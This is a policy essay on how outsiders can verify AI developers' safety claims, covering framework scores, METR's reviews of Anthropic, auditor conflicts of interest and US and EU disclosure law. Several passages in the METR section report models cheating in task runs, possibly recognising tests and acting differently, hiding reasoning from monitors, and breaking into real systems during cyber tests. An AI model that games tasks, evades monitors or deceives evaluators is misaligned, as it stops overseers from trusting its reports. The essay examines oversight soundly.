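In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used published documents to score twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers published their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

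One of their criteria is that a company should state in advance how well a safeguard must work once a model reaches a given level of danger. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through most steps of making a weapon until skilled testers need at least 200 hours to break its filter. Readers could then compare the published effectiveness figure with the promise.

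The assessment covers such thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 28% on this part, its lowest score of the four, and 75% on governance. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to develop ways of analysing AI risk. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry without any single company appearing to fall behind.

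Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A company could test its safeguards thoroughly and still score low because it hadn't promised to. The low percentages are therefore evidence that companies have made few commitments outsiders can hold them to, but only weak evidence about how good the safeguards are.

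### What silence means

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group of academics, covers a much wider range of disclosures, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The drop in the average doesn't necessarily mean that any one company became more secretive, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, and the earlier edition had relied on reports that the companies prepared for them. Safeguards make up only a small part of the index, so a buyer can't infer from IBM's score that it documents its safeguard tests better than Anthropic does.

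The gaps are larger outside the best-known American companies. In October 2026, researchers found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases (3.6%). They warned that this doesn't prove the other models weren't tested. A developer may have kept its results private or shown them only to a regulator, and many releases may be minor variants of models already tested. The count is good evidence of how little the public can check, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 857 models have weak safeguards.

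## Outside evaluators and their own conflicts of interest

An outside evaluator can sometimes read a developer's private results and tell the public whether they support the developer's claims. But an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

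Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a treatment group and made four changes there:

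- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant couldn't use the fee as leverage.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants in that group cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their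 true emissions.

Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the treatment group, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the false reports. The researchers introduced the first three changes together, and the central fee was higher than most plants had been paying. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

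The same incentive exists in AI, though the effect may differ in size. Like the plants in Gujarat, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Three ways to check a developer's claim

Suppose a developer reports that 10 of 1,000 attacks got past its filter and concludes that the model is safe to release. An evaluator who repeats the test might discover that a software error hid another 20 successful attacks. An evaluator who runs a different test, with newly written attacks, might get through 30% of the time. An evaluator who reviews the developer's argument might accept the original count but object that the developer didn't explain why a 1% failure rate was low enough.

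| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the developer's test | Software faults, miscounts, a lucky run | Attacks that are too easy, a lenient definition of failure |
| Running a different test | Weaknesses that the developer's attacks didn't reach | Mistakes in the developer's own calculation |
| Reviewing the argument | Unsupported conclusions, missing evidence, unexplained thresholds | False or incomplete data from the developer |

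The consultants and accountants who confirmed ShotSpotter's 97% figure and Meta's figures, respectively, checked existing numbers, so they had little chance of discovering that the numbers measured the wrong thing. FAR.AI and the GAO ran their own tests of AI safeguards and didn't need the developers' internal records. Reviewing a developer's argument usually requires confidential material, so the developer has the most influence over this kind of check.

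### Security products that score 100%

Vendors of antivirus and other security products have dealt with paid outside testing for decades. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testing companies, adopted a disclosure standard in 2018. It requires testers to publish a plan, notify the vendors whose products they will test, give those vendors a chance to comment, and disclose how they fund the test. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the standard. This check is useful, but a test that follows the standard can still use unrealistic attacks or produce incorrect results.

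The standard also gave vendors a say in the rules for testing their products. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and several vendors in 2018, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who didn't comply with the standard. It later dropped the case. A vendor can have both a fair complaint about a sloppy test and a commercial interest in easier tests, and outsiders may struggle to tell which motivated a proposed rule.

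Security vendors pay MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, to take part in its ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE's testers imitate a known hacking group step by step and record whether each product detected each step and how much detail it gave. MITRE tries to avoid being drawn into marketing by publishing the results without rankings or an overall score.

Vendors calculate their own scores from MITRE's tests. After the 2023 round, which imitated the Russian group Turla, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both advertised results of 100%. Such claims can be true but of little use to a buyer, because vendors knew in advance which group MITRE would imitate, and a product that raised an alarm at everything would also have detected every step. MITRE began testing for false alarms only in 2024.

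In 2025, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's evaluation, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers. Eleven vendors took part that year, compared with 19 the year before. The explanation is plausible, because preparing for an evaluation takes a lot of engineers' time, but a vendor that has already advertised a 100% score also has little to gain from another round and something to lose. MITRE couldn't compel anyone to stay, so buyers lost a current comparison that included three of the largest vendors.

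### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has produced the longest public series of outside reviews in AI. It has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* cover the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two others, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), cover the risk from models that automate research.

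| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | The report didn't adequately support this |
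| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 is low | Agreed, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold |

In March, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic, but it was uncertain about the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It warned that the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave differently in them. It also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer deciding whether to release the model wouldn't have had it.

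METR also examined the staff survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Three had at first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR couldn't tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card, so METR's contribution was to notice that the summary "0 of 16" overstated the result.

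In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models. Still, the results gave METR a reason to doubt that Anthropic's alignment tests had caught every kind of misbehaviour.

METR suggested that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to closer to 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and recognises every harmful action it sees, it has a 10% chance of catching an action that occurs once and a 65% chance of catching at least one instance of an action that occurs in ten sessions (author's calculations). A high detection rate on the checked sessions would not account for harmful actions in the unchecked ones.

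### What the reviewers could see

For the first review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, an internal critique, sample test data and answers to follow-up questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. To compare the answers with what employees believed, METR asked to interview staff who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees too, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is limited evidence.

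The questions did uncover one error. Anthropic initially answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real reasons, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

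A company preparing evidence for an outside evaluator can find its own mistakes before the evaluator reads anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, that the search had missed a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic had reported the original count honestly, but its search was incomplete, and a reviewer working only from its public account could not have corrected the error.

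Time and access varied between reviews. The first review took about ten weeks and the March 2026 review about three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees for the November assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's description of what it saw, which it publishes with each review, therefore deserves more weight than its name.

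None of these reviews is about whether Claude's filters stop someone trying to make a bioweapon. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but on more restrictive terms than METR now has.

### Redactions and vetoes

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews of March and 20 October, but didn't veto either. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and in October Anthropic redacted nothing. An unused veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to publish, though METR says the October review process changed none of its conclusions. In March, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was conducting the review, so blocking publication would have attracted attention.

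METR also read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the March report. It found the removals reasonable on the whole, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Readers can't verify this judgement, but it is better evidence than Anthropic's own assurance.

The November assessment shows how redaction can keep important details from the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97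 from one of the company's indicators.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could point this out only because it had read the private version. Scripps News reports that redactions still kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so readers learned that METR disagreed about the threshold without seeing all of its evidence.

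### Six embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies signed the voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation the same month. Their promises did not settle who would decide what the evaluators could publish. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

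Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named yet |
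| Third | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | METR |

In the upper two tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over METR's earlier reviews. SecureBio, which is examining protection against biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

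Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Protecting customers' conversations is sensible, but it limits what METR can check about safeguards. Figures such as the 55% drop in blocked requests come from customer traffic. METR might be able to check the totals, but it couldn't judge how many of the blocked requests were harmless without reading a sample of them.

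The team's small size also limits what it can do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is strong if readers expect assurance about the whole company, but it matters less if METR uses its access to investigate a few important claims thoroughly and says which ones it did not examine.

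Evaluators who share an office with the staff they evaluate may adopt their assumptions. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but each new one would need time to learn how the company's systems work.

### Who pays and who can shut the door

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict. But AI companies give it free access and tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also can't do its work without access, so a developer that disliked a review could respond by providing less access or fewer free tokens.

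Commercial ties can be harder to assess. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to sell Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging evaluation could make Claude less attractive to the customers Accenture sells it to.

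Auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest when selling other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The fees don't prove why Andersen missed or tolerated the problems, but US law afterwards barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients.

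Gray Swan, the security firm that tested Opus 5 for prompt injection, has a similar mix of roles. In late 2026 it launched a public tracker of AI hazards, with a statement on its funding and editorial control. It also works commercially with the developers whose products such a tracker covers. In 2025 it ran a red-teaming competition whose sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

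These connections give Gray Swan expertise and access that a newcomer would lack. A statement about editorial control can make clear whether a sponsor may alter an entry, but the firm still has an interest in winning the next contract. The coin jar experiment suggests that readers may not discount enough for a conflict even when they know about it. They would learn more from seeing whether Gray Swan applies the same published criteria to clients and non-clients.

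Government-funded evaluators do not depend on developers' money, but they still need developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the institute was then denied access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were released on 22 September. According to Politico's sources, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models abroad until US authorities had tested them.

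If those reports are right, the institute lost access because of a foreign government's policy, not because a developer feared its findings. Either way, British readers couldn't rely on their own government's specialists to check the models before release. The loss was partial and temporary. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and by November it was again testing an Anthropic model, the one behind Fable 5.2.

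### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a more permanent system in January. Their auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and would assess the whole company as well as individual models. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor took on trust:

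- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. The proposal sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 demand progressively stronger evidence. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

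To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. The Gujarat experiment supports these ideas, although its most direct remedy, assigning auditors at random, would require a pool of qualified auditors.

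Such a pool barely exists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality. Waiting periods would make this harder, because many people with the right skills work for developers. If five developers each hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 qualified people just to reach the staffing level that Krell considers inadequate.

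A related objection is cost. Deep audits take up the time of the developer's engineers as well as the auditor's, which a small company would find harder to afford than a large one. The proposal partly addresses this by setting lighter requirements for most frontier developers than for the leaders. But if developers pay the auditors, that brings back the conflict of interest the system is meant to control. Government money or a levy on the whole industry would weaken the link between an auditor's income and any one client, as the central pool did in Gujarat.

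Developers also worry about secrecy, since each additional person with access to confidential material could leak it. The proposal notes that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled conditions. For the most sensitive material, it suggests on-site access for only part of the audit team. This protects the developer, but readers have to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see. The proposal would let auditors publish a summary and give the unredacted report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

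The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work or influence if auditing became standard. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, although they include stricter rules for organisations like these.

A company could also let someone other than its managers choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would still depend on the company for access.

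Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is mainly concerned with the danger that AI systems escape human control, for which no settled measurements exist. A claim about a filter is often easier to audit. If a developer reports that 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, an auditor can examine the logs, the definition of a universal jailbreak and the testers' reports, provided the developer kept them.

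## Legal duties to substantiate and disclose safety claims

US advertising law gives companies a reason to keep evidence for their claims, such as the test logs an auditor would need. Several newer AI laws also require developers to publish information about their safety work, whether or not they advertise it. Neither duty guarantees readers a useful effectiveness figure, because a developer may make no advertising claims about its filters and may publish every required report without stating how often they fail.

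### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency. In a policy statement that it still applies, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove, such as "blocks 99% of attacks". A company that advertises that figure before testing it breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right, although the FTC may then decide not to sue.

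A company must have at least as much evidence as its advertisement says it has. A developer that advertises 1,000 hours of testing needs records of 1,000 hours. If the advertisement doesn't mention evidence, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a higher standard for claims about safety features, which need competent and reliable scientific evidence.

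The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. When Anthropic announced the 55% drop in blocks for Fable 5.2 and called the safeguards equally robust, customers could reasonably conclude that most of the eliminated blocks had been mistakes. If the FTC read the announcement that way, Anthropic would need evidence for that conclusion as well as a correct count of blocks. Anthropic may well have such evidence, but the rule doesn't require the company to show it to customers.

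### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

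The FTC's announcement doesn't specify what the 50% is a percentage of. Suppose 1,000 pupils walk through and five carry weapons, all of which the scanner detects. Staff would have to search about 500 pupils if half of the harmless ones set off an alarm, but only ten if half of the alarms are false.

A second charge concerned outside testing. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that Evolv promoted a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, all without telling customers. An AI developer that calls a review independent after editing out bad results could face the same charge, even if every number left in the review is correct.

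Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarm rates or test results, among other things, without competent and reliable evidence. It doesn't have to publish how it calculates those rates. Some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they could already judge the scanners for themselves.

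Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* quotes an Evolv co-founder who was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of the technology". That reading is generous to Evolv, because according to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings.

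The co-founder was right that Evolv paid nothing. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC used against Evolv allows only orders about future conduct. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was at the edge of the FTC's authority, and another commissioner dissented from it. The FTC has other ways to seek money, but a company that exaggerates a safeguard may face only an order to stop.

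### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company advertised over 98% accuracy on all types of AI text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In testing, the model was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

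The FTC described that 53% in two ways, both of which reflect badly on Workado's claim. Its legal analysis gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on AI-generated non-academic text, which would mean that the tool missed 47% of such text. That figure wouldn't measure how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. An FTC press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content. If that test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool did barely better than chance.

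Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, requires competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also keep detailed records of that evidence, including:

- its test protocols and the reasons for its choice of metrics
- the test data, where they came from and how many examples of each type they contain
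- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- its reasons for thinking that the test data match how customers will use the product
- its statistical analysis, including tables of correct and mistaken classifications

The company must also keep any test or complaint that contradicts the claim, for five years after it last makes the claim. A company under such an order that ran five tests and advertised the best result would have to keep the other four. This is a good defence against selective reporting, but only if the FTC asks to see the files.

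Workado doesn't have to publish any of these records. In its legal analysis of the proposed order, the FTC described a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed nor the final order contains that duty, although both refer to it by title. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing and publish their efficacy on its website. The FTC refused, saying the existing terms were adequate.

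### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI tools that help hospitals write clinical documentation. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need to know how a critical error differs from a severe one.

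Pieces would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs without finding a severe error to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below one in 100,000 (author's calculation, using the rule of three). The checking would also have to be extremely accurate, because a grader that wrongly flagged one good output in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in a test of that size.

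Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its reported error rate. In September 2024 it signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, which included no financial settlement.

Unlike either FTC order, the assurance requires Pieces to define any metric it advertises for its AI products and explain the calculation, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. I think this is the most useful of the three remedies for readers, because a hospital could see what Pieces counts as severe and whether the rate is per document or per sentence. But it binds only Pieces, which can avoid the duty by advertising no metrics.

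### Where advertising law may not reach

Nobody has yet tested in court how these rules apply to safeguards against AI misuse. Under US law, a deceptive claim must also be material, meaning, as the FTC explains it, important to a consumer's decision to buy or use a product. Since business customers have little reason to test for misuse by strangers, a developer could argue that a false claim about its biology filter did not influence any purchases. The FTC could reply that it treats safety claims as material and that many customers prefer a responsible supplier.

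The type of document may also affect whether a claim counts as advertising. A launch page is plainly advertising. A developer might argue that a 200-page system card is technical documentation, although companies publish these cards alongside the product and quote from them to promote it.

In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Under a 1984 policy, the FTC asks individual companies for their evidence privately and rarely publicises such investigations before they end, so the public may not learn for a long time whether the agency has asked about effectiveness figures.

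### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model.

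The report must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card with this information is enough. Because of the words "if any", a developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by reporting that. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

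SB 53 comes closest to requiring an effectiveness figure in its rules for the framework, where a developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess how well its safeguards work. A developer can describe that approach without publishing any results. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It would not normally cover a filter for election misinformation or a chatbot's response to a suicidal user.

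Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks posed by models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

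SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Unlike the FTC's rule, this ban doesn't depend on whether the statement would influence a customer, so it covers a false claim about a bioweapon filter. But it is weaker in that California must show that the statement was false or misleading, while the FTC can act against a company that had no evidence for its claim.

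Lawmakers exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This protects honest mistakes, probably including the mislabelled Fable figures that Anthropic corrected after two days. Lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and the new limit is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer (author's calculation), much less than it might lose by delaying a model.

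Incident reporting won't fill the gap either. DLA Piper (2025) lists events that developers must report, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. If a jailbreak produces working instructions for a weapon and nobody uses them, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, even though the safeguard failed. From 2027 the state will publish annual reports on these incidents, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to compare companies.

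Employees may be the best check on false statements, because they know which results a company left out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law extends whistleblower protections.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, and both require developers to publish a framework and a report for each new model. A company that already complies in California will therefore have little new to publish about its safeguards. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

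Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Their value to readers will depend on what the auditor must check. An auditor who checked only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a weak filter if the framework set a weak target, just as EY could approve Meta's figures under Meta's own definitions.

### The EU's code of practice

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't prescribe the tests in detail. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which covers these models in its Safety and Security chapter.

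Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including test results and a description of the safeguards. A developer that relies on a safeguard to justify a release must also assess whether people could get round that safeguard. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal an unrealistic test, but they are weak evidence of the grader's accuracy, because a grader that is wrong 20% of the time has a 33% chance of being right on all five (author's calculation).

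The code also goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluators. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office along with the signatory's own.

Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A European regulator may therefore know how many attacks a developer ran while customers see only a general description of the results.

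The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fines for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million (author's calculation).

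### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and other outlets reported. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. The FTC could still have a case against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the terms, because the advertising would be false.

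### Two developers who both comply

Suppose one developer lets skilled testers adapt their attacks, counts partial answers as failures and reports that 5% of 1,000 attacks succeeded. A competitor runs 300 old jailbreaks, counts only complete answers and reports that none succeeded. Both describe their tests honestly and name their outside evaluators.

Both developers could satisfy California's SB 53, which requires a summary of the results but sets no common test, unit or definition of failure. New York's law follows the same model. In Europe, the AI Office could object to the competitor's test, because the code calls for rigorous methods that reflect the state of the art. But the code doesn't prescribe a common set of attacks or a threshold for failure, and the public might never see the objection. The FTC could act if the competitor advertised its filter as unbreakable, but probably not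 if it accurately reported zero successes in 300 attempts. So a customer could compare 5% with 0% and choose the weaker filter, even though neither developer had broken any of these rules.

Lawmakers have good reason not to require every developer to run the same test. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure these safeguards, and a test written into law would soon be out of date and give developers a fixed target to train against. These objections apply much less to requiring each developer to publish its number of attempts and its definition of failure, since Texas obtained a similar promise from Pieces without choosing a metric.

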